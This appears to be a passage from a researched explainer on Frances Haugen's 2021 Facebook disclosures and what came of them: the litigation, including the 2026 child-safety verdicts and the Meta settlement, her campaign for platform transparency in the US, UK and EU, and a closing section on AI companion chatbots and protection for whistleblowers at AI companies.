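After the hearing, Facebook said in a statement that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question. She had worked there for just under two years, and the last claim is also broadly right. She told senators that she had not worked directly on data retention, on parental consent for research with children, or on how profitable teenagers were.

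Haugen's position at Facebook does not change what the company's researchers wrote on their slides or the numbers they reported. It matters more where she explained why executives acted as they did, as with the election safeguards, because she was reasoning from documents and office talk about meetings she had not attended. Those parts of her testimony deserve less weight than the documents.

Zuckerberg made a better objection on an earnings call that October, saying that people were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. Haugen did choose what to photograph, partly guided by a reporter's questions. The obvious remedy was for Facebook to publish the rest. It had released two of the Instagram presentations on 29 September, with its own critical notes attached, but never released its research more generally.

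### The SEC and the investors' lawsuit

By early December 2026, the SEC had taken no publicly known enforcement action over Haugen's complaints. The agency keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell a dropped inquiry from one that never started. Either way, the route that gave her the most legal protection had produced little visible result in five years.

Investors have pursued much the same theory. They sued on 12 November 2021, with the Ohio Public Employees Retirement System and a second pension investor, PFA, as lead plaintiffs, according to their law firm BLB&G's case page, *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*. They allege the publicity cost shareholders more than $100 billion, a claim Facebook called meritless, according to the Associated Press' *Ohio retirement fund sues Facebook over investment loss*. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud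 Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety* reports that the complaint drew largely on Haugen's information and that a federal judge refused to dismiss it. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to fraud. In December 2025 the investors asked to proceed as a class, relying on the teen research and XCheck, according to MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case*. No court has yet decided whether Facebook deceived them.

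### Child-safety suits and the 2026 verdicts

The cases that have cost Meta money concern children, and most of them needed evidence that Haugen did not have. New Mexico's case was about sexual exploitation, and the state built it partly on decoy accounts in which investigators posed as minors. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully broken consumer-protection law by concealing what it knew, and imposed $375 million in penalties. *Meta’s $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a judge ordered another $567 million in August, ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance.

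A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jurors awarded her $6 million and assigned Meta 70% of the liability. Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than anything users had posted, which helped them avoid Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for users' content. They also had to prove what had happened to one particular person, which they could not do with leaked surveys. Meta responded that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

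Haugen's influence is easier to trace in the federal case. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the state attorneys general began their investigation after the Journal's 2021 stories about Instagram. They sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive, hidden the risks and collected data on children under 13. Haugen had touched on the subject of the last allegation at the Senate hearing. She said that enough children give their real ages for Facebook to estimate everyone else's, and that the company's analyses found that as many as 10–15% of ten-year-olds in a given cohort might be on Facebook or Instagram.

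By the time the trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, the states had other witnesses. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal studies showed young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). In a 2021 survey he helped design, about one in eight users under 16 reported an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous week. This survey also relied on self-report, but it asked teenagers what had happened to them, which they are better placed to know than what caused their moods. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a safety feature they said he had promoted publicly even though few teenagers used it.

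Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, on 26 August, in the trial's second week. The judge approved the deal the same day. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, about $5 billion of which depends on whether TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. The total is a little over a quarter of Meta's 2025 profit. The terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, an option for a feed without personalised ranking for the same users, and an independent auditor. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. Meta denied the allegations, and the jury never ruled on them because the trial stopped early.

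Thousands of other claims remain. On 30 October, Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

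## Advocacy for transparency, from social media to AI

Much of the evidence in the cases against Meta came out only because courts ordered the company to produce it, years after Haugen's disclosures. Since 2021, she has been asking governments to make that kind of disclosure routine.

### Why a feed is harder to inspect than a car

In an October 2026 interview for the British magazine Prospect, Haugen told Connor, in *Facebook whistleblower*, that societies had spent 150 years working out how to govern physical technologies. Engineers test cars for safety, and anyone can scrape the paint off a coffee mug and check it for lead. Meta, she said, was the first company to make an "intangible, personalised product" on a large scale. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

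1. Cars of the same model are nearly identical, so a tester who buys one learns about all of them.
2. Every user's feed is different, so a tester who opens the app learns about one feed.
3. To find out what a ranking change does to people, someone has to apply it to some users and not others, then compare them. The company controls the ranking, so only the company can do this.
4. The evidence therefore has to come from inside, either because a law compels the company to release it or because an employee takes it out.

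Step 3 is too strong. Haugen made the same claim in Sullivan's podcast *The Frances Haugen interview* (2023), saying that only the platforms can really do causal studies of social media and depression. But outsiders have run causal studies of social media. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in their well-being. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' feeds on X without the company's help. Volunteers who saw fewer hostile partisan posts felt slightly warmer towards the other party.

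These methods let outsiders test some things, at some expense, but they work badly on phone apps. They also reveal nothing about the experiments a company has already run, while the company itself can test nearly everything and keep the results private.

### The reforms she asked Congress for

In her Senate statement, Haugen asked first for "full access to data for research not directed by Facebook". She compared Facebook's regulators to a transport department that could only watch cars drive down the highway. In *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), given to a House subcommittee that December, she said no other remedy would work unless the law made Facebook share the data behind its claims and submit to oversight.

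At the Senate hearing, she also proposed a specialist regulator where people who had worked on these systems could spend part of their careers. She said hardly anyone else knew how to interpret the companies' experiments. She was probably right about the shortage of expertise, but a regulator staffed this way would depend on people who might expect to return to the industry.

Haugen would keep Section 230's liability shield for what users post but remove it for a company's decisions about what to promote, because companies have "100 percent control over their algorithms". Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies* therefore correctly described her as a supporter of Section 230, and Benton Institute's *Facebook Hearing* correctly reported that she wanted to reform it. But a lawsuit over a post's promotion is often also a lawsuit over its content. Daphne Keller of Stanford had argued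 earlier in 2021 that liability for amplification would push platforms to bury lawful speech, much as liability for hosting would push them to delete it.

The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Haugen also wanted Facebook to add friction to sharing by making users click on a link before they shared it, as it had around the 2020 election. She favoured ordering feeds mainly by time, with some demotion of spam, an approach close to that of the search product she had launched at Google+. Neither change requires anyone to judge whether a post is true. In the later experiment with chronological feeds, however, users saw more untrustworthy content.

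She opposed relying on a break-up of the company. She told the senators that if Facebook lost Instagram, most of the advertising money would go with Instagram, and Facebook would go on endangering people around the world with less to spend on safety. This is slightly at odds with her complaint that Facebook wouldn't spend enough on safety when it was rich, but she was surely right that a smaller company could keep the same ranking formula. The government's attempt at a break-up failed at trial. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not shown that Meta held an illegal monopoly.

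The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which three senators announced in December 2021, was the bill closest to her first request. It would have required platforms to give data to vetted researchers. Neither that Congress nor the next one passed it.

### Evidence to the British and European parliaments

Haugen's evidence in London on 25 October 2021, printed in the UK Parliament's *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), was more technical than her Senate testimony. She spent much of it on large Facebook groups. By her recollection, about 60% of what people saw in the News Feed came from groups. She described a group with half a million members that might produce 500 to 1,000 posts a day, of which only three reached the feed. The rule for ranking posts therefore matters a great deal.

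Her remedy was to require groups above a certain size, perhaps 10,000 members, to recruit their own moderators and review every post. This would slow big groups down whatever their politics or language. She also wanted Facebook to publish a running feed of results from its experiments, even with little detail about what each one tested. Outsiders could then see how much harm the company was accepting in exchange for how much growth.

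Haugen asked whether a post in a private group is still private once 10,000 or 25,000 people have seen it, and suggested opening such posts to researchers. She acknowledged that someone who has not come out might confide in a large group, but answered that such groups are already unsafe and that letting people think otherwise is more dangerous. That is a better reason to warn people than to let more strangers read their posts. Privacy can be a legitimate reason to restrict researchers' access as well as an excuse for secrecy, since Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, got its data on millions of Facebook users through an academic researcher's app.

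Haugen cited Twitter as a better example because it released a tenth of its public tweets for outsiders to analyse and, she said, behaved better because it knew others were watching. But Twitter, now X, has since ended free access to its data, in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. Tech Policy Press reports that Reddit has also removed tools and that researchers have been threatened with lawsuits.

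On 8 November 2021, Haugen spent nearly three hours with a committee of the European Parliament. She called the Digital Services Act a potential "global gold standard" and argued that Europe's many languages could force platforms to fix their systems instead of moderating mainly in English. She warned against a proposed exemption for news media, which she expected disinformation campaigns to exploit.

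### Her influence on the two laws

AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, credits Haugen with having significantly influenced the introduction of the Digital Services Act and the UK Online Safety Act, but she could only have influenced their later text, because both were proposed before she was publicly known. The European Commission proposed the first in December 2020, and the British government published a draft of the second in May 2021. UK Parliament minutes show that peers moved to set up the committee on the British draft in July 2021, also before she was publicly known.

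| Issue she raised | Text before she testified | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| EU: data for researchers | Vetted academics could obtain data | Non-profit researchers qualify too, and platforms must open publicly visible data |
| EU: exemption for news media | Some members of the European Parliament wanted one | No exemption, though a separate 2024 law gives news media some protection |
| UK: harm to society | The draft covered harm to individuals | Still individual harm, with foreign interference added as a priority offence |
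| UK: data for researchers | The regulator, Ofcom, would only report on the subject | Ofcom still only reports; a separate 2025 law lets ministers create a scheme |

The European changes matched what Haugen wanted, but researchers and campaign groups were already lobbying for wider data access, and disinformation specialists also opposed the media exemption. In Britain, she pressed hardest for the inclusion of societal harm. She told the committee that leaving it out would be "a grave danger to democracy", but the government left most of it out.

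Damian Collins, who chaired the British committee, said that her evidence had strengthened the case for an independent regulator with power to audit the companies, according to VanillaPlus. He said this before she testified in London, and the draft bill already gave the job to Ofcom. Haugen seems to have made two existing bills easier to defend and harder to weaken, but nobody can show that any particular clause came from her.

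In May 2022 she returned to the European Parliament and warned that without enforcement the Digital Services Act could become "a dead letter". The part she cared about most, researchers' access to platform data, has been slow to work. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* that the data Meta and TikTok give researchers are inadequate for the independent auditing the law is meant to enable. The Commission had reached a similar preliminary conclusion about both companies in October 2025. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

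### Luminate, Bryson Gillette and the Council for Responsible Social Media

Haugen had professional help with this tour. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, handled her press and government relations in Europe. In the United States she worked with Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm run by Bill Burton, a former spokesman for Barack Obama. Politico reported in October 2021 that Omidyar's foundation had also given $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid the year before.

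Critics asked whether Omidyar, a billionaire with his own views on big technology companies, was steering her, and conservatives pointed to Burton's Democratic background. Haugen told The New York Times that she had accepted money from groups Omidyar backed only for travel and similar expenses, and that she could support herself because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. Luminate began helping after she had gone public, so its support can't have been why she took the documents, though it may be part of the reason she reached so many legislators so quickly.

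In October 2022 Haugen joined the Council for Responsible Social Media, a project of the campaign group Issue One. Dick Gephardt, a Democrat, and Kerry Healey, a Republican, chaired the council. Issue One's *Dangerous by Design* (2023) lists her alongside the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the former CIA director Porter Goss and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. The council backed the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

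She had more success in Vermont, where she testified for a children's design code in February 2024. The governor vetoed a bill containing the code that year but signed a later version in 2025, to take effect in January 2027. In her *Testimony in Support of Kids Code* (2024), she argued that platforms can find underage users without checking identity documents by combining 10 or 15 methods, even if each might be only 95% precise.

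The arithmetic mostly supports her. If ten methods each catch 30% of underage users, independently of one another, together they catch 97%, since the chance of escaping all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. But the mistakes add up too. If 5% of the accounts each method flags belong to older users, and the methods make different mistakes, about 14% of all flagged accounts would be flagged wrongly. A platform would need an appeals process, and some people may have to show identity documents after all.

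### *The Power of One* and Beyond the Screen

Haugen's memoir, published in June 2023, bases much of its policy argument on a comparison with Ralph Nader. Congress passed a car safety law within a year of his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the American car industry. Haugen wanted to know why nothing similar had happened after her own disclosures.

Her answer to Sullivan was that perhaps 100,000 automotive engineers could confirm what Nader wrote. Insurers paid for crash research because they saved money when the carmaker was to blame, and injury lawyers looked for defects. Haugen calls this an ecosystem of accountability. She said social media had nothing like it, and that no college class anywhere taught the trade-offs of designing a social network.

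Bethany McLean, reviewing the memoir for The Washington Post, preferred its broader wisdom to the case against Facebook and thought the title unfortunate. The title does fit the argument badly, since by Haugen's own account one person with documents achieves little unless many others can check them and have a reason to act.

Haugen's non-profit, Beyond the Screen, was an attempt to supply those others. Politico reported the plan in June 2022, and the non-profit launched that September in partnership with Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded (Rappler, 2022). Beyond the Screen had three projects.

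The first, which the organisation called both Duty of Care and Standard of Care, was to be an open database of harms. It would list "levers" that could reduce each harm, and ways to use each lever. For example, one lever is keeping children under 13 off a platform, and one way to do this is to search bios for phrases like "fourth grader". Beyond the Screen's *Standard of Care* says that lawyers could use the database to show what a company had failed to do, and that investors could use it to set standards. The organisation had funding for a one-year test of the method in three areas: children and families, national security, and content moderation.

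The second project, Minimum Viable Queries, would define the least data that platforms must publish for the public to oversee them. Haugen's example was a weekly count of children online after 11 p.m., midnight, 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. Such a count is her best answer to the privacy objection because it identifies nobody and would still embarrass a company into acting.

Beyond the Screen's *Minimum Viable Queries* is less convincing about the 2020 advertising boycott of Facebook. It says the boycott fell apart because nobody had independent data to contradict the company's claim to have solved hate speech. But the organisers had planned the boycott for a single month, and Facebook had millions of advertisers, so it might have failed even with such data.

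The third project was a simulated social network on which students could try out design choices, as they do experiments in a chemistry lab.

Little seems to have come of these plans. *Tech Policy Lab Partners With Beyond the Screen* (LoJacono, 2023) described students from Duke and Georgetown spending the summer on a "forthcoming Wiki". Duke Science & Society's *Examining Social Media Harms* shows a student poster from that work, now filed under past projects. By June 2026 Beyond the Screen listed all three under "Previous projects", with no results from any of them, and named no current ones. Its website still invited support, but the organisation looks dormant. Haugen has kept giving talks and interviews.

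### AI companions and AI whistleblowers

Haugen told Sullivan in 2023 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would require "very similar conversations" about openness. In June 2026, she told Pascual (2026), in *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*, that the next major legal battle would be over the AI friends that minors talk to.

That battle had arguably begun. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose, whose think tank is partly funded by technology companies, warns against extending social media bans and age verification to chatbots and recommends transparency and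 parental controls. Haugen would probably agree with much of this, since she also thinks identity checks don't work.

Her argument about inspection needs some adjusting for chatbots, because anyone can question a public chatbot, which makes it easier to test than another person's feed. But a tester sees only replies, and a company can dismiss a bad reply as a mistake. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. Outside testing could not have shown that the company had approved such replies in writing.

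In October 2026 she told the radio programme Here & Now that helping whistleblowers is the best hope of reining in AI, according to WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026). She had already told the British committee that an American bus driver who sees a danger has a phone number to call, but that she had no idea where to take her national security concerns at Facebook.

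AI employees are not much better placed. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that most insiders at the leading AI developers did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and describes US law as a patchwork. California has protected some of these employees since January 2026, but only when they report the risk of a catastrophe to the authorities or within the company. That law would not protect an employee who gave a newspaper a document like Meta's chatbot rules, and Haugen faced much the same gap in 2021.

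### Disclosure without enforcement

In the June interview, Haugen said that "we are worse off today" than when she leaked the documents. Cadwalladr was harsher that October, writing that "less than nothing has happened" to hold Meta to account. Meta had settled with the states weeks earlier, so Cadwalladr's claim is hard to defend if it refers to penalties. It is more defensible about openness, given how many research tools have closed.

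Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford had made the general objection in 2018 that seeing how a system works does not give anyone the power to change it, and that exposure that leads nowhere can breed cynicism. Haugen largely accepts the first point. She told Sullivan that the prospect of fines would turn safety staff from an expense into a way to avoid fines. But she thinks transparency has to come first, because a regulator without data won't know what to fine.

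Leaks can also make companies more secretive. In September 2025 current and former Meta researchers alleged that after Haugen's disclosures the company's lawyers had begun screening, and sometimes blocking, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If the researchers are right, future whistleblowers will have less research to disclose. That would weaken Haugen's case for relying on whistleblowers and strengthen her older case for compulsory disclosure.

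The 2026 settlement partly achieves that by giving Meta an independent auditor, which Congress never did. One of those researchers, Jason Sattizahn, was unsure how much the settlement's restrictions would achieve. He told New England Public Media (2026) that children had always found it "incredibly easy" to get around such limits, often through tiny changes that the technology's developers had not predicted.
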